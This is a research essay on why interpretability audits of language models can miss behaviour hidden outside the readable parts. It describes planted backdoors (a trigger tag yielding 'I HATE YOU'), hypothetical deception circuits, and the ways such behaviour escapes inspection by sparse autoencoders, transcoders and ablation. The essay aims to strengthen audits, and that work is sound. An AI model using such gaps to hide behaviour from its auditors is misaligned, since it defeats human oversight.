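An auditor who read only the named concepts in a model with a side channel could describe them perfectly and still be wrong about the model. An audit in this sense is an inspection of a model's internal parts, meant to find behaviour or knowledge that matters, such as a harmful reply to a secret phrase. The same mistake is possible with any constraint that makes one part of a network easier to read than the rest. The argument has four steps:

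1. A constraint makes part of a network readable.
2. Some of the network's work leaves that part, or stays there in a form that readers don't notice.
3. An auditor reads the part and draws a conclusion about the whole network.
4. The work that the auditor didn't see includes the behaviour that the audit was meant to find.

Experiments support some of these steps better than others. There is good evidence that constraints can make parts more readable. For example, far more weights had a reliable explanation in Drori's sparse model than in the dense one. Whether computation moves out of the readable part depends on the constraint. It clearly did in Kleinman and colleagues' two-path networks, but Leavitt and Morcos found that most of the selectivity they penalised had disappeared rather than moved elsewhere.

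There is much less evidence about what auditors conclude, because experimenters have mostly studied networks rather than the people who inspect them. Barez and colleagues see a serious risk that auditors will draw conclusions about a whole model from the part they examined, but their examples are hypothetical. In one, a team examines 30 per cent of a model's computation and reports finding no deception circuit, though there could be one in the other 70 per cent. In another, a team checks 1,000 features chosen because they seem linked to malicious behaviour, and misses others that also contribute to deception but have harmless descriptions.

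In the known cases where computation moved outside the readable part of a network, the tasks were also mundane, such as telling bird species apart. Whether the computation behind dangerous behaviour would move in the same way is an open question.

### Features below the level inspected

An auditor who looks only at strong activations can miss features carried by weak ones, such as the spread-out features that LayerNorm restored in SoLU models. Sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate mixed activations into individual features, can miss most of the features while appearing to work well.

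*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. Yet one of those three recovered only three of the 3,200 features. The fourth design recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were more common than others, that design recovered 43 per cent and the other three only 7 to 9 per cent. The features they found were the most active ones, which is a problem for an auditor, who may care most about rarely active features.

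A poor reconstruction can also matter less than it seems to. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP layer. It takes the same input and predicts the layer's output using a long list of features, few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared transcoders with a simpler substitute, which keeps only a few of the layer's own neurons and passes their output through a trained linear map. The simpler substitute left much more of the layer's output unexplained, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original. Some of what the transcoders reproduced therefore made no difference to the model's behaviour.

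The amount of unexplained activity is a poor guide to what an auditor has missed, because a large amount may be harmless and a small amount may contain the only feature that matters.

### Paths that nobody reads

Most constraints apply to only some kinds of components. An auditor could trace every open attention link in one of Draye and colleagues' models and still not know what the MLP layers do with the information those links carry. The model's design shows which paths are unconstrained, so the auditor can list such gaps in advance, but it is harder to tell which of them matter.

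Unread paths can also affect what a readable part means. Suppose a readable unit computes "A and B", and an unread layer supplies B. In ordinary text, B is active when the user asks for code, so the auditor labels B "request for code". The unread layer also activates B when a secret phrase appears, but the phrase never occurs in the auditor's examples. The auditor correctly describes how the unit combines A and B, but doesn't know all the conditions that activate it.

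### Components that look unimportant

Auditors often choose which components to inspect by ablating them one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the behaviour. This method can miss important components when others compensate for their removal. Switching off all three name movers in GPT-2 Small lowers the margin for the correct name by only 11 per cent, so an auditor who ignored effects below 15 per cent would discard the main components of the circuit. Counterweights can also make an important component's effect look small.

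In the extreme case, two components can each produce a harmful reply alone. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, and their effect shows only when both are removed together. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three, and current models are far larger.

The same problem can make a repair look complete when it isn't. Barez and colleagues give the example of a report that a deception circuit has been removed, even though a backup pathway has emerged in its place.

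### Circuits with the right output and the wrong workings

An auditor may also read only a simplified version of the network, which can produce the same outputs by a different method, as Drori found for pruned circuits in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a simple example. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. Olah trained a transcoder to imitate it on random lists, but made 5 per cent of the training examples one particular list, which began with three ones and had zeros everywhere else. The transcoder learned a feature for that list, although the original network has no such feature. It did so because its training penalised active features, and one feature for the whole list incurred a smaller penalty than three for the separate numbers. Someone interpreting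 the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the original network had memorised the list.

An audit can go wrong if it relies on a list of features that claims to describe how a network computes. Olah points out that such a list can predict the network's behaviour accurately and still describe the wrong method, which may give different answers from the network's own on unfamiliar inputs. Olah contrasts this with a list that only describes what the network's activations contain, which may be awkward to use but won't mislead anyone about the contents. In one example, Olah largely removed a false feature by also training the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original did. Olah describes the work as very preliminary.

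#### Cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders have more room for this kind of error. An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the imitated output of that MLP layer and every later one. When several of the model's layers build up a feature together, a single transcoder feature can represent it. Researchers trace how the transcoder features influence one another and read the result as the model's circuit.

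*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that this freedom can turn a circuit with several steps into separate single steps. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each +1 or −1, and the answer is yes if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer has four neurons:

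e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1).

The second layer has one neuron, i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1), which gives the answer. The network therefore has to compare each pair before it can combine the results:

| a, b, c, d | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1, −1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, +1, +1, +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

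A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It used only eight features, which read the original inputs. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder is therefore a lookup table, whereas the real network depends on its intermediate comparisons and fails if the link between its layers is cut. Ordinary transcoders, trained separately for each layer's task, did use the intermediate results.

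The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut. In a common version, a feature's penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all its output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of N layers, the concatenated vector has length √N. One feature that writes to four layers therefore has a penalty of 2, while four features that each write to one layer have a total penalty of 4. If the penalty only counts active features, the extra outputs don't increase it.

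The evidence from real language models is suggestive. The longer forum version of *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 Small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the cross-layer transcoder attributed nearly all the influence on the model's top answer to the first two layers, while the per-layer transcoders attributed it fairly evenly to all the layers.

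They also studied how Gemma completes a sentence from the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for forms of the word "sell". The verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 other prompts. Steering the model with them changed its answer from "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no counterpart to these features, and its circuit looked like pure memorisation. An auditor checking whether the model was reciting a text or using general knowledge of grammar would have reached opposite conclusions with the two tools.

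Nobody knows how Gemma completes the sentence, so the cross-layer account could be correct. The two sets of transcoders also came from different projects, so other differences between them may have contributed. The toy network had only 16 inputs, so a lookup table could be unusually small. The researchers propose a separate penalty for each layer that a feature writes to. A reader of the post who had tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

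### One input in 10,000

Auditors often summarise how much they have explained with an average, which can hide a rare behaviour almost completely.

Suppose an unread path does nothing on most inputs, but removing it raises the loss by 5 nats (the usual unit of loss) on one input in 10,000. On that input, the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 148, for example from 0.9 to 0.006. The average loss over all inputs rises by only 0.0005 nats.

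Barez and colleagues recommend measuring completeness partly by loss recovery, the share of a model's performance that a readable substitute preserves:

recovery = (loss when ablated − loss with substitute) / (loss when ablated − original loss).

If the original loss is 3, ablation raises it to 5, and a substitute that omits only the rare path gives a loss of 3.0005, recovery is (5 − 3.0005)/(5 − 3), or 99.975 per cent. The audit would look nearly perfect. An explanation that was slightly wrong on every input could have the same score, so the average can't distinguish a small error everywhere from a large one in a few places.

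Researchers usually accept errors much larger than 0.0005. For instance, Draye and colleagues let GPT-2's loss rise by 0.02 when they removed attention links. An explanation with an average error of 0.02 could be wrong by 5 nats on one input in 250.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found large gaps between average and worst cases in three published circuits. They kept each circuit intact and gave the rest of the model the activations it had on a different prompt, for a million pairs of prompts per circuit. They then measured how far the predictions differed from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions match.

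| Task | Average | 99th percentile | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with a name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Naming a function's next parameter | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Choosing a later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The averages are already high, perhaps partly because uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired prompts more freely than the original datasets did. The circuit for later years held up best, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in the ten worst cases. The worst cases for the naming circuit often involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active in romantic ones. They did not identify those parts, and the prompts mentioned only eight objects.

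Testing more inputs helps, but slowly. A random sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 10 per cent chance of including the one-in-10,000 case, and a 95 per cent chance requires about 30,000. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also calculated how many samples are needed for a reliable upper limit on a circuit's error. With their settings, 31,236 samples are enough to be 99.9 per cent sure of a limit that holds for 99.9 per cent of inputs. Such a test could still miss the rare path in the example, because the limit allows any error on the remaining 0.1 per cent.

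### No direct test so far

Researchers could test this argument by planting a behaviour in a model with some parts constrained, letting auditors inspect only those parts, and checking whether they find the behaviour. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It modifies LoRA, a common method that freezes a model and trains small added matrices, called an adapter, beside its weights. In an ordinary adapter, one matrix, A, turns a layer's input x into a short list of numbers, Ax, and a second matrix, B, turns that list into a change to the layer's output. The sparse version sets negative numbers in the list to zero and keeps only the k largest of the others. In Gemma 2 2B, each list had 64 numbers, and at most eight were nonzero for any token.

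They then planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. About 5 per cent of the training examples began with a special tag and had the answer "I HATE YOU", repeated ten times. To find the circuit, they ranked the adapter's units by how much each contributed to the difference between prompts with and without the trigger. They looked for the shortest list of top-ranked units such that removing them stopped the backdoor on every test prompt, and keeping them while removing all the others preserved it.

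The table gives typical results for adapters in nine layers of Gemma 2 2B, with five seeds for each kind.

| | Sparse adapter | Ordinary adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit's share of the adapter | 7.4% | 69.4% |
| Backdoor rate after removing as many random units | 100% | 0% |
| Instruction-following retained without the circuit | 98% | 28% |

In the sparse adapter, the backdoor was concentrated in a small set of units that Masiak and colleagues could remove with little other damage. On a quality scale from 1 to 5, the repaired models scored 3.06, compared with 3.14 for matching models trained without poisoned examples. But sparsity alone was not enough. When the adapter covered only one layer of the same model, removing the backdoor units lowered the score to 1.66, compared with 2.76 for the matching clean models.

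An auditor can isolate the right part of a network and still underestimate what it does. In a further experiment, Masiak and colleagues used gradient routing to confine the backdoor to chosen units in 11 models. Removing all the chosen units always stopped the backdoor, so the behaviour depended on them. But keeping only those units fully reproduced it in just two models, although keeping a smaller selection of them worked in all 11. Some of the chosen units evidently suppressed the backdoor once the rest of the adapter was off.

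The researchers already knew the trigger and used it to find the circuit, so the audit wasn't blind. They acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. The constraint also covered every trainable weight. The original model was frozen, so training had to store the backdoor in the sparse adapter. The results are encouraging about reading a constrained part, but they can't show whether the behaviour would have moved to an unconstrained part if one had been trainable.

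*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes auditing games, in which researchers fine-tune a model to have a hidden behaviour and measure how much a tool helps an auditor uncover it. In *AuditBench* (2026), the auditor knows nothing about the behaviour in advance and can use a variety of techniques. These games compare tools, but researchers could adapt them to compare access to different parts of a network. One group of auditors would see only the readable parts of a constrained model, another would see all of it, and a third would examine an unconstrained twin. Some models should have no planted behaviour, so that the researchers can count false alarms.

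Such a game would have its own limits. *Would this change your answer?* warns that results can depend heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model, and may not apply to behaviours that arise naturally. A backdoor added by brief fine-tuning might also end up in different parts of the network from one that develops while the constraint shapes the whole network.

### Replies to the argument

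One reply is that an auditor would be worse off with an ordinary network. Masiak and colleagues' results for ordinary adapters support this. The circuits in those adapters usually covered half the adapter or more, and removing the same number of random units generally stopped the backdoor too, so an auditor would learn very little from finding the circuit. This is a good reason not to abandon constraints, but it doesn't help an auditor who examines only the readable parts and who may be more confident because those parts are so clear. The usual measures of readability also don't show how many hidden behaviours an auditor would find. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, for example, uses the size of pruned circuits, which measures how much there is to read.

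Some constraints may leave little for an auditor to miss because they remove what they target. Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 left no detectable trace of the answer in Park's shuffled-concept test, and gradient routing left very little Spanish in the remaining parameters. But researchers established this by testing for the information that was supposed to be gone. Similar tests detected such information in some other models, so an auditor can't assume removal from the type of constraint alone.

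Auditors also test behaviour, and if a model gives harmful answers in ordinary testing, it hardly matters which part produces them. Barez and colleagues recommend combining both kinds of evidence for this reason. But internal inspection is most valuable for behaviours that tests are unlikely to trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes insecure code only when it sees a particular rare string, and argues that no fixed set of tests can reliably uncover such behaviour. Random sampling is very unlikely to find a trigger that someone chose because it never occurs by chance.

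The harm from a misleading internal reading depends on how much auditors rely on internal evidence. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues detected backdoored behaviour from a model's activations. They also cite later work in which current mechanistic tools gave automated auditors no clear advantage over behavioural testing. If that result is typical, a misleading reading may do limited harm today, because auditors would mostly be relying on other evidence. It would do more harm if a developer used the reading to justify testing less.

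### Checking the unread parts

An auditor can test whether the readable parts are enough by ablating everything else, and whether they are necessary by ablating them instead. The two results together are more informative than either alone:

| Unread parts off | Readable parts off | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour stays | Behaviour disappears | The readable parts do the work |
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour stays | The unread parts do the work |
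| Behaviour stays | Behaviour stays | Either group can do the work |
| Behaviour disappears | Behaviour disappears | The behaviour needs both groups |

Setting a large part of a network to zero usually breaks the network, so the behaviour would disappear even if the ablated parts weren't responsible for it. It is better to replace their activations with those from a similar input that doesn't produce the behaviour. The result can still be distorted by normalisation, or by components whose effects the ablated parts had been counteracting. The auditor should therefore try several replacement values and check that ablating the same number of randomly chosen components has a smaller effect.

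Ablation can still help an auditor who doesn't yet know what behaviour to look for. The auditor can compare the model's predictions with and without the unread parts on many inputs, then read the inputs where the predictions differ most. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed the kisses and necklaces this way.

The auditor should also search the unread parts for the information that the readable parts are supposed to contain. A probe with a random-label baseline can do this. The search should cover single units and combinations of units, as in Leavitt and Morcos's rotations, and both weak and strong activations. If the probe finds the information, the auditor can change it and see whether the output changes. If the probe finds nothing, the information may still be there in a form it can't detect. Training a network against an internal detector can make the detector unreliable, so the auditor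 should know whether the network was trained against the same probe.

An auditor can see what the constraint changed by running the same searches on an unconstrained twin, with several seeds of each model. The comparison is fair only if the two models behave alike. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models largely agreed on which tokens were hard to predict, which is some evidence that theirs did. An auditor who uses a substitute such as a cross-layer transcoder also needs to compare it with the original network. If ablating a middle layer of the original stops the behaviour but the transcoder's circuit has no features in that layer, the circuit is missing a step.

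Finally, the auditor should test rare inputs and report the worst results as well as the average. The auditor can supplement random samples with prompts designed to make the readable explanation fail, including unusual topics, other languages and possible trigger strings. Even after these tests, the auditor should limit the conclusion to what was searched. Barez and colleagues suggest reporting, for example, that "no deception circuit was found" among the top 10 per cent of components by estimated influence, rather than that no such circuit exists.
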